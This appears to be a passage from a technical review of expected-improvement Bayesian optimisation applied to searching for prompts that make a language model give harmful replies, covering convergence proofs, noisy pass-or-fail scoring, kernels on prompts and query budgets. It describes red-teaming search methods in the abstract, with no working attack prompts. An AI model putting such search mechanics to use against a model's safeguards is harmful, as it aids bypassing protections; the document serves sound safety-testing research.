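Ordinary use of expected improvement breaks several of these assumptions, even when the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Testers refit the kernel as scores come in, many choose the Gaussian kernel, and the system under test may return a different score on every run. Mathematicians have constructed functions on which the search never finds the maximum, both for refitted kernels and for the Gaussian kernel. For noisy scores, they have proved that some versions of the method converge, but they have not proved it for the most familiar version.

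### Estimating the scale from the scores

A tester seldom knows in advance how much the failure score varies, so any fixed σ is partly a guess. A fixed σ also makes the search depend on the score's units, so grades from 0 to 100 can lead to different queries than the same grades divided by 100. EGO avoids both problems by using a maximum-likelihood estimate of σ from the scores.

Locatelli proved that the search converges for Brownian motion with fixed parameters. Locatelli was also the first to show, in a 1997 result reported by Bull, that the search may not converge at all if the tester estimates the parameters. Bull proves the same for a broad family of kernels of finite smoothness, which includes every Matérn kernel.

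If the length-scales stay fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

σ̂² = Q/n, with Q = (y − μ̂**1**)ᵀV⁻¹(y − μ̂**1**),

where V is the table of correlations between the tested inputs (K divided by σ²) and μ̂ is the estimated mean. Q measures the roughness of the smoothest function that fits all the scores, up to an added constant. More exactly, it is that function's squared norm, computed with σ = 1. Each new query adds a constraint, so Q never falls. It also never exceeds R², where R is the norm of f itself, because f fits the scores too.

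Dividing Q by n makes sense if f is a draw from the prior, since each query then adds σ² to Q on average. But if f is in the RKHS, Q stays bounded, so σ̂ is at most R/√n and shrinks towards zero, which makes the surrogate's standard deviations far too small.

Bull traces the damage through the constant in his convergence rate. With σ written out separately, the constant is proportional to

(R + σ) · τ(R/σ) / τ(−R/σ),

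with τ(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z) as before, and R/σ in place of the earlier B. The ratio enters because the prediction at the true maximiser can be too low by R/σ standard deviations.

For large x, τ(x) is close to x and τ(−x) is close to φ(x)/x², so the ratio τ(x)/τ(−x) grows roughly as 2.5x³e^(x²/2). Here x = R/σ̂, which is at least √n under maximum likelihood, so the ratio grows at least exponentially with the number of queries n. It is at least about 7,900 after 9 queries and about 10²⁵ after 100.

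### How the search abandons a region

Bull constructs a function on which the search fails, because a useless upper bound does not prove failure. After rescaling, most inputs score 0.5, and the score dips smoothly to 0 in one region. Bull can make this region as small as he likes, so the initial queries probably all miss it. The search may query the region a few times after that, but the shrinking σ̂ eventually keeps it away.

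Candidate A lies in the dip, with a predicted score 0.5 below the incumbent and a standard deviation of 0.2σ̂. Candidate B lies on the plateau among many tested inputs, with a predicted score equal to the incumbent and a standard deviation of 0.001σ̂. When σ̂ = 1, both have an expected improvement of about 0.0004. When σ̂ has fallen to 0.25, B's expected improvement is 0.0001 and A's is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. The search will therefore choose almost any point on the plateau before it returns to the dip.

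The search makes only finitely many queries at the bottom of the dip, so some small patch there receives none. Bull adds a narrow spike inside that patch, where the score rises to 1. As in the density argument, the search cannot detect the spike, and its best score stays at 0.5 however long it runs. In failure testing, the equivalent is a narrow failure among inputs on which the model otherwise behaves unusually well, such as one odd phrasing of a request that the model nearly always refuses.

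### Bull's corrected estimate

Bull's remedy is to set σ̂² = Q, without dividing by n. With fixed length-scales, this estimate can only rise, and it never exceeds R². In the constant above, R + σ grows with σ while the ratio falls, and Bull balances the two by aiming for σ = R. The ratio is then τ(1)/τ(−1) = 1.083/0.083, or about 13, and the constant is about 26R. Its minimum is nearer 9R, at a σ slightly above 3R, but setting σ to any fixed multiple of R stops the constant from growing.

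There is little room for an estimate between Q and Q/n, because the counterexample works for every estimate cₙQ whose multiplier cₙ falls faster than 1/log n.

With the corrected estimate, the search converges on every f in the RKHS at the same rate as before, n^(−min(ν,1)/d) up to logarithms, even if the tester refits the length-scales within fixed bounds. The guarantee is weaker than the one for a fixed σ, because no single constant covers all functions up to a given norm. The constant depends on how far Q falls short of R², and the scores may make f look much smoother than it is.

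If all the scores so far are equal, as in Jones's sine-wave example, expected improvement is still zero everywhere. Bull then requires the tester to choose queries that would eventually fill the domain, such as uniformly random ones. A tester whose model scores 0 on the first few hundred inputs is therefore searching at random, without using the surrogate, until some input scores above 0.

Bull's other modification is to make a fixed share of queries random throughout the run, which restores convergence even with the maximum-likelihood estimate. Later proofs often rely on assumptions that exclude the problem. The guarantee in *HapBO*, for example, still requires a fixed kernel and noiseless scores.

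### A Gaussian kernel can hold the search at its starting point

Expected improvement can also fail with a fixed kernel if the kernel is too smooth. Yarotsky studies the interval from −1 to 1 with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and the function f(x) = exp(−x²). The search starts at x = 0, where f has its maximum of 1.

With μ₀ = 0, a single query at 0 makes the predicted mean exp(−x²), which is exactly f. Later queries only confirm the prediction, but the standard deviation at untested points is still positive, so the search continues. The predicted score at a point x is 1 − exp(−x²) below the incumbent, or about x² when x is small.

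Yarotsky proves tight bounds on the surrogate's variance. After K queries, the variance at x is roughly the product of the squared distances from x to the tested points, multiplied by a factor that shrinks faster than exponentially in K. At x = 0.5, the standard deviation therefore becomes tiny while the predicted score stays 0.22 below the incumbent, so the expected improvement is almost zero. As x approaches 0, this shortfall shrinks like x², but the standard deviation shrinks only like |x|. Points close enough to 0 therefore have a shortfall of at most about one standard deviation, and the search moves there.

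Yarotsky's numerical run shows how quickly this happens.

| Query | Position x | Predicted shortfall, 1 − exp(−x²) | Expected improvement at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.0036 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | −7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.8 × 10⁻²² | 2.2 × 10⁻²² |
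| 9 | −4.1 × 10⁻²² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

From the seventh query on, each expected improvement is roughly the square of the one before. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which quickly run out, so Yarotsky used 300.

This does no harm on f itself, since the first query found the maximum. But the queries are not dense, so we can add a second, higher peak where none of them fall, for instance between 0.23 and 0.77. The new function can have derivatives of every order, and the search misses its higher peak. EGO's stopping rule would end this run after four queries, because the next expected improvement, 0.0013, is below 1% of the best score. Yarotsky proves that such a function exists for a Gaussian kernel of any width.

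Bull's rate for the Gaussian kernel still holds, because it covers only functions in that kernel's RKHS. Those functions are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. None of them can match exp(−x²) around 0 and then rise to another peak.

Yarotsky gives several reasons for caution about what the result means in practice. It concerns one dimension, while most applications have more. Real budgets may be too small for this long-run behaviour to appear. A tester can easily restore convergence by occasionally taking a query from a fixed dense sequence. The set-up is also very special, since f matches the kernel exactly and the search begins at the peak. EGO's spread-out initial queries would already disturb this path.

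Yarotsky nevertheless concludes that expected improvement with such smooth kernels is hard to trust except on a narrow class of very smooth functions. He recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, which suits failure scores because they may change sharply between similar inputs.

### The nugget in practical software

Closely spaced queries also cause numerical problems in ordinary runs. If two tested points nearly coincide, two rows of the table K are nearly identical, and rounding errors can ruin the calculation of K⁻¹. Programmers therefore add a small number ε, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K. The library scikit-learn adds 10⁻¹⁰ by default.

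*Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the two-variable Branin function. Without a nugget, the calculation failed on a set of 25 random queries and about 75 chosen by the search.

The nugget has the same effect on the surrogate as noise of variance ε in the scores. Some uncertainty remains at every tested input, so the search can return to the neighbourhood of good ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, for noiseless scores and any f in the RKHS, the average regret of the search with a nugget tends to zero. Average regret is the mean amount by which the scores of the T queries fall short of the maximum. This average falls at least as fast as T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian kernel and T^(−ν/(2ν+d)) for Matérn kernels with ν > ½, up to logarithmic factors. The bound again contains the ratio τ(B)/τ(−B), where B is an upper bound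 on the norm of f.

An evenly spread grid does not have this property, because it keeps querying poor regions as often as good ones. Average regret therefore distinguishes expected improvement from a grid, whereas the worst-case rates for simple regret do not. It is less clear that this difference matters to a tester. Bull points out that nobody incurs the cumulative regret in pure optimisation, and a query that finds good behaviour uses no more of a tester's resources than one that finds a failure. The result still gives some assurance about the best score found, because its regret is never more than the average.

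Without the nugget, the question is open. The proof needs a positive lower bound on the expected improvement at the true maximiser, but an exact surrogate gives that point zero expected improvement once the search has queried it.

The best size for ε is also uncertain. On two-dimensional functions drawn from a Gaussian-kernel prior, average regret after 200 queries was 0.040 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.097 with ε = 10⁻⁴. With a Matérn kernel, the choice of ε made almost no difference.

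### Random replies and the best observed score

A language model usually draws each token at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful reply on one run and a refusal on the next. A query then returns f(x) plus noise, where f(x) is the average score the tester wants to know. If the noise is normal with variance λ, the only change to the kriging formulas is that K + λI replaces K, where I is the identity matrix.

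The earlier example had μ₀ = 0.10, σ = 0.40 and one observed score of 0.40. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.30, the predicted mean at the tested input is 0.29 instead of 0.40, and the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.24 instead of zero.

Expected improvement also requires an incumbent, and under noise the tester no longer knows the best true score among the tested inputs. The simplest substitute is the best observation, which tends to be too high because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by noise. Suppose a hundred prompts all have a true score of 0.30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best observation will average about 0.55. A new prompt with a predicted mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 then has z = −5 and an expected improvement of about three billionths, although the surrogate predicts that it is as good as anything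 tested.

Pass-or-fail grading makes the problem worse. A prompt that fails one time in ten has f(x) = 0.1, but a single failing run returns 1, the highest possible score, so no later observation can exceed it.

*Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a long search may come to choose inputs almost entirely for their uncertainty. Suppose that noise has pushed the best observation 0.01 above the true maximum. The best observation never comes down, so z falls without limit as the standard deviations of the chosen queries shrink. The ratio Φ(z)/φ(z), which measures how strongly the predicted mean affects expected improvement relative to the standard deviation, falls from 1.25 at z = 0 to 0.19 at z = −5 and continues towards zero.

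Wang and colleagues conjecture that this drift is too fast for average regret to vanish, but they have not proved it. They also cite a 2013 benchmark by Picheny and others in which the best observation did relatively poorly under noise.

### Incumbents based on predicted means

The usual alternatives use the surrogate's predicted means, which smooth out some of the noise by pooling scores from similar inputs. The incumbent can be the highest predicted mean in the whole domain or the highest among the tested inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that average regret vanishes with either choice for the Gaussian kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > ½.

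The average regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4) for the Gaussian kernel and T^(−ν/(4ν+2d)) for Matérn kernels, up to logarithmic factors. These rates hold when f is drawn from the prior and its slope is limited, the tester knows the kernel, and the noise is normal with the same known variance everywhere. Restricting the incumbent to tested inputs worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

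The proof depends on a lower bound on expected improvement. The incumbent is the predicted mean at some input, so the expected improvement there is φ(0) times the standard deviation at that input. With noise, that standard deviation falls no faster than about 1/√T. The chosen query must have at least as much expected improvement, so its predicted mean cannot be many standard deviations below the incumbent.

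The rest of the argument uses information gain, which measures how much a set of queries can reduce uncertainty about f. For the Gaussian kernel, the maximum information gain from T queries grows only like (log T)^(d+1). This slow growth limits the sum of the variances at the chosen queries, so most queries in a long run must have small standard deviations and therefore small regret.

When the incumbent is the best observation, every input may have a predicted mean well below it, so the lower limit no longer holds. Wang and colleagues prove only that either the average regret vanishes or the gap between the true maximum and the best observation shrinks quickly. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* had already bounded this gap at a rate of T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian kernel and T^(−ν/(2ν+d)) for Matérn kernels, up to logarithmic factors.

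A small gap between the best observed score and the true maximum is poor evidence that the search has found a bad prompt. If the noise is normally distributed, a tester who ran one harmless prompt repeatedly would eventually observe a score above the true maximum by luck, and the gap would close even though the search had found no bad prompt.

In practice, Wang and colleagues recommend using the highest predicted mean among the tested inputs as the incumbent, because finding the highest in the whole domain requires solving another global optimisation problem before every query. In their experiments, average regret fell towards zero on most of six standard test functions with either predicted-mean incumbent. Using the best observation as the incumbent worked about as well when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. They estimated the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood, so the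 theorems do not apply to these experiments.

The proofs also don't cover functions in the RKHS. The known error bounds for noisy scores are much wider in that setting, so the argument no longer shows that average regret vanishes. Earlier researchers obtained bounds by changing the expected-improvement formula, for instance by inflating the standard deviation, but these changes can make the search perform worse in practice.

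### An incumbent that falls as uncertainty shrinks

*Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) does cover functions in the RKHS, with ordinary standard deviations but a different incumbent. It also allows the noise variance to be unknown and to differ between inputs. Testing language models requires this because the variance of a pass-or-fail score is f(x)(1 − f(x)), which is 0.25 for a prompt that fails half the time and about 0.01 for one that fails once in a hundred runs.

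With a budget of T runs, the method repeats each chosen input a number of times proportional to log T, which is enough to estimate the local noise. From these estimates, Wang and colleagues derive a multiplier Λ such that, with high probability, every true score lies within Λ standard deviations s of its predicted mean m throughout the search. The incumbent is the highest value of m + Λs in the domain, which is the highest score still plausible anywhere. It can exceed the true maximum, as a lucky observation can, but unlike a lucky observation it can fall as the standard deviations shrink.

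At the end, the tester reports the tested input with the highest m − Λs, so a prompt with one lucky score and high uncertainty is unlikely to be chosen. With high probability, the regret of the reported input is at most of order T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian kernel, up to logarithmic factors. With noisy scores, no method can achieve a better power of T. For Matérn kernels with ν > d/2, the rate is T^(−(2ν−d)/(4ν+2d)). At ν = 2.5, the exponent is −3/14 in two dimensions and −1/18 in four, and there is no guarantee in five or more dimensions.

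The search can do much better than these bounds. On a four-dimensional function with a Matérn kernel, the mean regret fell from 2.59 after about 3,000 runs to 0.10 after about 22,000. The noise had a standard deviation of at least three quarters of the function's range, and the surrogate used the correct kernel. Both budgets are far above the few hundred evaluations typical of Bayesian optimisation.

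Pass-or-fail scores do not quite fit the theorem, which requires normally distributed noise whose variance stays above some positive number. On a prompt where the model never fails, the variance is zero. The theorem also assumes the kernel's parameters are known. None of these guarantees for noisy scores covers a tester who refits the kernel during the search, so they do not rule out a failure to converge like the one Bull found.

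## Convergence on a finite set of prompts

Prompt space is finite, so most of the assumptions behind the convergence proofs are unnecessary. If every query returns the exact score and the search can always find the prompt with the highest expected improvement, it reaches the true maximum of any failure score, continuous or not. However, the only limit on how many queries it may need is the number of prompts, and testing every prompt in turn gives the same guarantee.

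### The finite-set argument

The following is a derivation from the formulas above, not a published theorem, although Yarotsky states its main step. Suppose there are N prompts, the kernel is strictly positive definite, and the queries have no noise. The first query can be any prompt, and each later query maximises expected improvement exactly.

At a tested prompt, the surrogate's standard deviation is zero and its predicted mean, m, is the observed score. That score is at most the best score so far, b, so the expected improvement, max(m − b, 0), is zero.

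If the kernel is strictly positive definite, expected improvement is positive at every untested prompt. The standard deviation s is above zero there, and expected improvement equals s[φ(z) + zΦ(z)]. The bracketed term is the average of max(t + z, 0) for a standard normal t, which is positive because t has a nonzero probability of exceeding −z for any z.

The prompt with the highest expected improvement is therefore always an untested one, as long as any remain. The search never repeats a query, so after N queries it has tested every prompt, and the incumbent is the true maximum.

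A search that never repeats a point eventually evaluates every point in a finite set. On an interval, never repeating a point does not guarantee convergence. Yarotsky's search, for example, never repeats a point but keeps closing in on zero forever.

The argument does not require f to lie in the kernel's RKHS, though on a finite set every f does. Let μ₀ = 0, let K be the kernel matrix for all N prompts, and let f be the vector of their scores. Weighting the kernel functions by K⁻¹f then reproduces the scores exactly. The RKHS norm of f may be very large. If one prompt scores 1 and all others score 0, the norm is 1/s, where s is the standard deviation that would remain at the failing prompt after the tester had queried all the others.

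Convergence on a finite set hardly depends on the formula for expected improvement. Vazquez and Bect required a rating to be continuous, among other conditions, but continuity is unnecessary on a finite set. The search therefore also converges when it rates prompts by their probability of strictly beating the best result so far.

### Fitted parameters, smooth kernels and rounding

The argument applies to each query separately and depends only on the signs of the expected improvements. It therefore still holds if the tester refits the kernel after every query, provided each fitted kernel is strictly positive definite and has a positive scale σ̂.

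Bull's counterexample for fitted parameters, in which the search stays on a plateau and abandons the dip, does not apply when the set of prompts is finite. Each query removes one candidate from the plateau, and once none are left, the search must return to the dip, however small the expected improvement there. The Gaussian-kernel counterexample does not apply either, because this kernel is strictly positive definite on any set of distinct points. But if the plateau contains 10⁹⁰ prompts, the budget will run out before the search has tried them all.

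The condition on σ̂ fails when all the scores so far are equal, as in Jones's sine-wave example. The fitted σ̂ is then zero, and an arbitrary tie-break may choose a tested prompt. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the fitted scale by a bonus factor to counter overconfidence, but this would leave a scale of zero unchanged. *A hierarchical expected improvement method for Bayesian optimization* (2019) keeps the estimated variance from collapsing by letting one hyperparameter grow in proportion to the number of queries. The simplest remedy is to break ties in favour of untested prompts.

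Rounding can also turn positive numbers into zeros. If the scores of two prompts have a correlation of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, a computer using double precision stores it as exactly 1. Once the search has tested one of the prompts, the computed standard deviation at the other is zero.

Expected improvement can round to zero on a computer even when the standard deviation is positive. Suppose an untested prompt has a predicted mean 0.40 below the incumbent and a standard deviation of 0.01. Then z = −40, and the expected improvement is about 10⁻³⁵³. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer returns zero. *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (Ament, Daulton and colleagues, 2023) reports that expected improvement vanishes numerically in many regions, and that the problem generally worsens with more observations and more dimensions.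 Working with the logarithm of expected improvement avoids this underflow.

A nugget also breaks the argument. As *A Computationally Stable Approach to Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2010) notes, the fitted surface may then no longer pass through the observed scores, and tested prompts keep a positive expected improvement. With a nugget of 10⁻¹⁰, the standard deviation at the incumbent is about 10⁻⁵ and its expected improvement is about 0.000004. An unexplored prompt with z = −4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an expected improvement of only about 0.0000014. The search would query the incumbent about seven more times, learning nothing, before trying the unexplored prompt.

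The tester can prevent this by removing tested prompts from the candidate list. The search then finds the maximum within N queries, even if the acquisition function returns random numbers.

### One failure hidden among N prompts

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens. A guarantee of success within 10⁹⁴ queries has no practical value. No search method has a better guarantee for every f, so a sharper analysis of expected improvement cannot produce one.

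Suppose that exactly one of the N prompts fails, with a score of 1, that all the others score 0, and that each prompt is equally likely to be the failing one. Any search method that makes no random choices gets only scores of 0 until it finds the failure, so its queries up to that point follow a list fixed before the search began. It succeeds within n queries only if the failing prompt is among the first n entries, which contain at most n different prompts. The probability of success is therefore at most n/N.

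A method that makes random choices is equivalent to picking one such list at random. The bound holds for each list, so it also holds on average. Any method that never repeats a prompt reaches n/N exactly, so expected improvement does only as well as testing prompts in alphabetical order. With a million queries and 10⁹⁴ prompts, the probability is 10⁻⁸⁸.

The result depends on how rare failures are, and a large prompt space does not by itself make them rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of queries before a non-repeating method finds one of F failures placed at random among N prompts:

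(N + 1)/(F + 1).

Testing prompts in random order, without repeats, takes about 2,000 queries on average to find the first failure in a pool of 10,000 prompts with 4 failures, and about 100 if the pool has 99 failures. If one prompt in a thousand fails, the average is about 1,000 queries in any large space, even one with 10⁹⁴ prompts. When failures are that common, a tester may not need a surrogate.

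### Where an advantage can come from

The hidden-failure limit is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorems. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's scores among the prompts produces a function that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened version of the original theorem, in which all search methods that never repeat a prompt have the same average performance over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The N functions that each place a single failure at a different prompt form such a set.

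Real failure scores are surely not shuffled at random among prompts, since a model that answers one dangerous request will often answer a paraphrase of it. But *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that this does not favour any particular method. The tester also needs a reason to think that the chosen method does well on the likely functions.

For expected improvement, that reason has to come from the kernel. If the kernel models the scores of different prompts as independent, all untested prompts have the same predicted mean and standard deviation, and the search has only a tie-breaking rule to choose among them. If the kernel models scores as correlated for prompts that do fail together, a raised score on one directs the search towards the others.

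Igel and Toussaint show that limiting how much the score can change between neighbouring inputs is enough to break the no-free-lunch condition. Suppose that changing one token can change the score by at most 0.1. If a 20-token prompt scores 1, prompts that differ from it by one token must score at least 0.9, and those that differ by two must score at least 0.8. A search that finds one of these prompts can follow the rising scores towards the failure.

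Finding a prompt with a positive score may still be hopeless. The limit guarantees a positive score only within nine token changes of the failure. About 3 × 10⁴⁷ prompts lie that close, but they make up only about 3 in 10⁴⁷ of the whole space. To be useful, a kernel must treat prompts as similar even when they differ by many more tokens, for example because they share a topic or a style of request.

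### Kernels with too few features

Many practical kernels are not strictly positive definite on prompt space. A common choice describes each prompt by r numerical features h₁(x), …, h_r(x) and uses the linear kernel

k(x, x′) = σ²[h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + h_r(x)h_r(x′)].

With μ₀ = 0, this is the same as assuming that f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_r h_r(x) for r unknown weights. If r noiseless queries have linearly independent feature lists, they give r equations that determine all the weights. The surrogate's standard deviation is then zero at every prompt, including untested ones. With 1,000 features, 1,000 such queries reduce it to zero at all 10⁹⁴ prompts.

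From then on, expected improvement is max(m − b, 0), and the search no longer explores. It queries a new prompt only if the fitted weights predict that the prompt will score above the incumbent. If they predict this for no prompt, expected improvement is zero everywhere.

Suppose there are two binary features. The first is 1 if the prompt mentions a weapon, and the second is 1 if it asks for a story. A plain question about a weapon scores 0, and a request for a harmless story scores 0.1. The weights are then 0 and 0.1, so the surrogate predicts 0.1 for every story about a weapon, with no uncertainty. This equals the incumbent, so expected improvement is zero for these stories, and the search may never test one even if the tested model would score 0.9 on it.

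If all r queries score 0, all the weights are 0, and the surrogate predicts with certainty that no prompt fails.

Linear kernels are popular because they make the calculations fast. Menet and colleagues use one so that the time and memory for each update scale with the square of the number of features and do not grow with the number of queries. They note that every kernel is linear in a suitable feature space, but that space may need many dimensions. A linear kernel needs at least N features to be strictly positive definite on N prompts.

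Adding noise or a nugget to the model keeps the standard deviation above zero. *Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube* (Wycoff, 2026) does this with a surrogate that has D + 2 coefficients for D input variables. But queries that give precise estimates of the few coefficients still reduce the uncertainty at every input, including inputs unlike any the tester has tried. Applying a Gaussian or Matérn kernel to the feature lists removes the limit on rank, because both kernels are strictly positive definite on distinct lists.

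Neither kernel can distinguish prompts with identical features. For example, a representation that only counts words gives the same features to "Explain how to stop the attack, not how to start it" and the same sentence with "stop" and "start" exchanged. Their scores are then perfectly correlated under either kernel. After a noiseless query of one, the other has the same predicted score with a standard deviation of zero, so the search may never test it. The finite-set guarantee therefore covers only one prompt from each group with the same representation.

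The problem also arises outside text. *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* (Ancilli, Wedenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for molecules written as token sequences, using a kernel that compares molecular fingerprints, usually 2,048 bits long. The kernel divides the number of bits set in both fingerprints by the number set in at least one, so two molecules with the same fingerprint have a kernel value of 1 even if they differ in other ways.

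Noise removes the guarantee even with a strictly positive definite kernel, because one query no longer determines a prompt's score. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* studies how to identify the best option on a finite grid with confidence when measurements are noisy, and shows that expected improvement is far from optimal for this problem.

### The hardness of exact maximisation

The finite-set argument assumes that the search can find the prompt with the highest expected improvement. An exact method would need to rule out most prompts without examining them.

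Wycoff shows that there is probably no efficient general algorithm for maximising expected improvement, even with a very simple surrogate that maps a cube onto part of a sphere and fits a linear model there. An algorithm that maximised expected improvement with this surrogate could also solve MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAXCUT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would imply that P = NP.

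The construction gives each node one coordinate of the cube. For each link between nodes i and j, the past queries include two points close to the centre. Coordinates i and j are both slightly positive in one point and both slightly negative in the other, and all other coordinates are zero. Every past score is 0, so expected improvement is highest where the variance is highest. The two queries reduce the variance most in directions where coordinates i and j have the same sign. The variance is therefore highest at a corner of the cube where as many linked pairs as possible have opposite signs, and those signs give the best division of the network.

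Since the maximum lies at a corner, a search restricted to the corners is just as hard. With D nodes there are 2^D corners, which correspond to strings of length D over a two-token vocabulary. The difficulty therefore arises for strings even when the vocabulary has two tokens rather than 50,000.

This result is about the worst case, and Wycoff notes that typical problems may still be tractable. However, when Wycoff tried three general-purpose solvers on the closely related problem of maximising the variance, none improved on the usual approach of running a local search from several starting points.

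### Local search and shortlists

In practice, software searches for a good candidate, which may not be the best. In *Efficient Global Optimization*, Weihs, Herbrandt and colleagues (2017) spread candidates over the entire domain, narrow the search around the best one, and repeat the whole process several times. This works for numerical inputs. For mixed inputs, the software package *mlr3mbo* (2026) changes one parameter at a time and restarts from a random point after too many steps without progress.

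For prompts, the corresponding step is to change one token. A prompt of 20 tokens has 20 × 49,999, or about a million, neighbours, so checking them all means evaluating expected improvement about a million times. The search can still stop at a prompt that no single-token change improves, even when changing two tokens together would improve it.

Another option is to draw a random shortlist in each round and query the prompt with the highest expected improvement. Suppose a generator produces M new prompts in each of n rounds, and each prompt has probability p of being a failure. The search considers nM prompts, so the probability that it queries a failure is at most nMp. With 200 rounds, shortlists of 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁹, this bound is 0.2%, however good the surrogate is. Querying 200 random prompts from the same generator finds a failure with probability at most np, so the surrogate can raise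 the chance of finding one by a factor of up to about 10,000. It comes close to that only if it nearly always picks a failure when the shortlist contains one.

A fixed shortlist of prompts is simpler to analyse. The search can evaluate expected improvement for every prompt on the list, so the finite-set argument applies in full. However, the guarantee then covers only the worst prompt on the list, which may not be the worst in prompt space.

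### Proofs for inexact maximisation

If an inexact search always picks an untested prompt, it still tests all N prompts within N queries. The earlier convergence rates also hold for an inexact search, provided that each chosen input has at least a fixed fraction of the maximum expected improvement. A local search over prompts does not guarantee such a fraction, and the tester cannot calculate the fraction it achieves without knowing the maximum.

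Kim, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*, study two other rules, Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound, which rates an input by its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They define η as the chosen input's rating divided by the highest rating available, and add up the shortfalls 1 − η over the run. Average regret still tends to zero if this total grows slowly enough. Their proof does not cover the case where η stays at 0.9, because the total then grows in proportion to the number of queries.

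An expected-improvement search can accept any input rated above a fixed fraction of the highest rating because the ratings tend to zero as the search converges, so even choosing an input with half the highest rating loses very little. An upper confidence bound is a plausible score for the input, so it need not tend to zero. If the highest bound is 0.90, a search that accepts 90% of it may choose an input with a bound of 0.81, a loss of 0.09, and can lose a similar amount on every query.

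Kim and colleagues also prove that the accuracy improves fast enough if the search picks the best of t uniformly random points at query t. In d dimensions, the inexactness then adds a term of order T^((d−1)/d) to the total regret after T queries, up to logarithmic factors. Per query, this is T^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many queries, or about a million times in 20 dimensions. On six test functions with two to six variables, random points did about as well as standard optimisers, but these runs used 100t points at query t. The theorem assumes a box of real numbers and a smooth kernel, so that a random point close to the best one has nearly the same rating, which is not assured for random prompts.

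Menet and colleagues prove a bound that applies to finite sets without any notion of distance. Their method fine-tunes a language model to generate each candidate with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the scores so far, rather than maximising a rating. When f is drawn from the surrogate's prior, the expected total regret is at most the usual bound for exact sampling plus the accumulated gap between the language model's distribution and an ideal one. For the average regret to vanish, the average gap must vanish. The theorem does not show that fine-tuning achieves this, and Menet and colleagues warn that the gap may dominate the bound because gradient updates lag behind the ideal distribution. They start from a pretrained model and adapt it cautiously to keep the gap small.

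Ancilli and colleagues also use expected improvement, but they draw the next string at random instead of taking the one with the highest value. A pretrained generative model assigns each string w a probability P(w), and their method aims to draw w with probability proportional to P(w) × EI(w). If sampling is exact, the surrogate is noiseless and the kernel is strictly positive definite, EI is zero at every tested string, so no string is drawn twice. The finite-set argument then covers every string the generator can produce.

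The generator can outweigh the surrogate in this product. Suppose it produces string A with probability 10⁻⁶ and string B with probability 10⁻³, and their expected improvements are 0.05 and 0.004. Exact maximisation would choose A, but the random draw is 80 times as likely to choose B as A. This weighting suits molecule design, where most strings are invalid and the generator has learned to avoid them. In failure search, it steers the tester towards prompts that resemble the generator's training data and away from unusual strings, even when the unusual strings have higher expected improvement.

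## How many queries the bounds require

A regret bound that falls like n^(−1/d) halves each time the number of queries n grows by a factor of 2^d. This is because the bound shrinks with the distance from an arbitrary input to the nearest tested one, and halving the spacing of a d-dimensional grid multiplies the number of points by 2^d. For the rate n^(−ν/d), the factor is 2^(d/ν). The table gives this factor for four values of d with ν = 2.5, ignoring logarithms. Machine-learning systems often represent a text as a vector of 768 numbers, so d = 16 would be a heavily compressed representation.

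| Guarantee for expected improvement | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 16 | d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull's rate, n^(−1/d) | 4 | 64 | 65,536 | about 10²³¹ |
| Near-optimal rate, n^(−ν/d) | 1.7 | 5.3 | 84 | about 10⁹² |
| Noisy scores, n^(−ν/(4ν+2d)) | 49 | 446 | 114,000 | about 10¹⁸⁶ |

Going from 50 queries to 200 lowers the near-optimal bound by about 20% in 16 dimensions and by less than half a percent in 768.

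These bounds describe the worst case and don't predict how many queries a particular search will need. For a fixed Matérn kernel, the 2026 proof by Vázquez and Petit replaces Bull's factor of 2^d with 2^(d/ν), the best possible in the worst case. The worst case is a flat function with one narrow bump. If the score rises gradually over a wide region around a failure, a search may need far fewer queries. The factors also leave out the constant in front of the rate, so they don't determine the bound's initial size.

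Bull doubts that convergence rates alone capture how well a global search performs. The time needed to find a basin of attraction, the region from which a local search would climb to the maximum, may matter more. Faster rates exist for functions that have finitely many optima and are roughly quadratic near each one, but these rates apply only after the search has entered the right basin, which is usually the hard part of failure testing.

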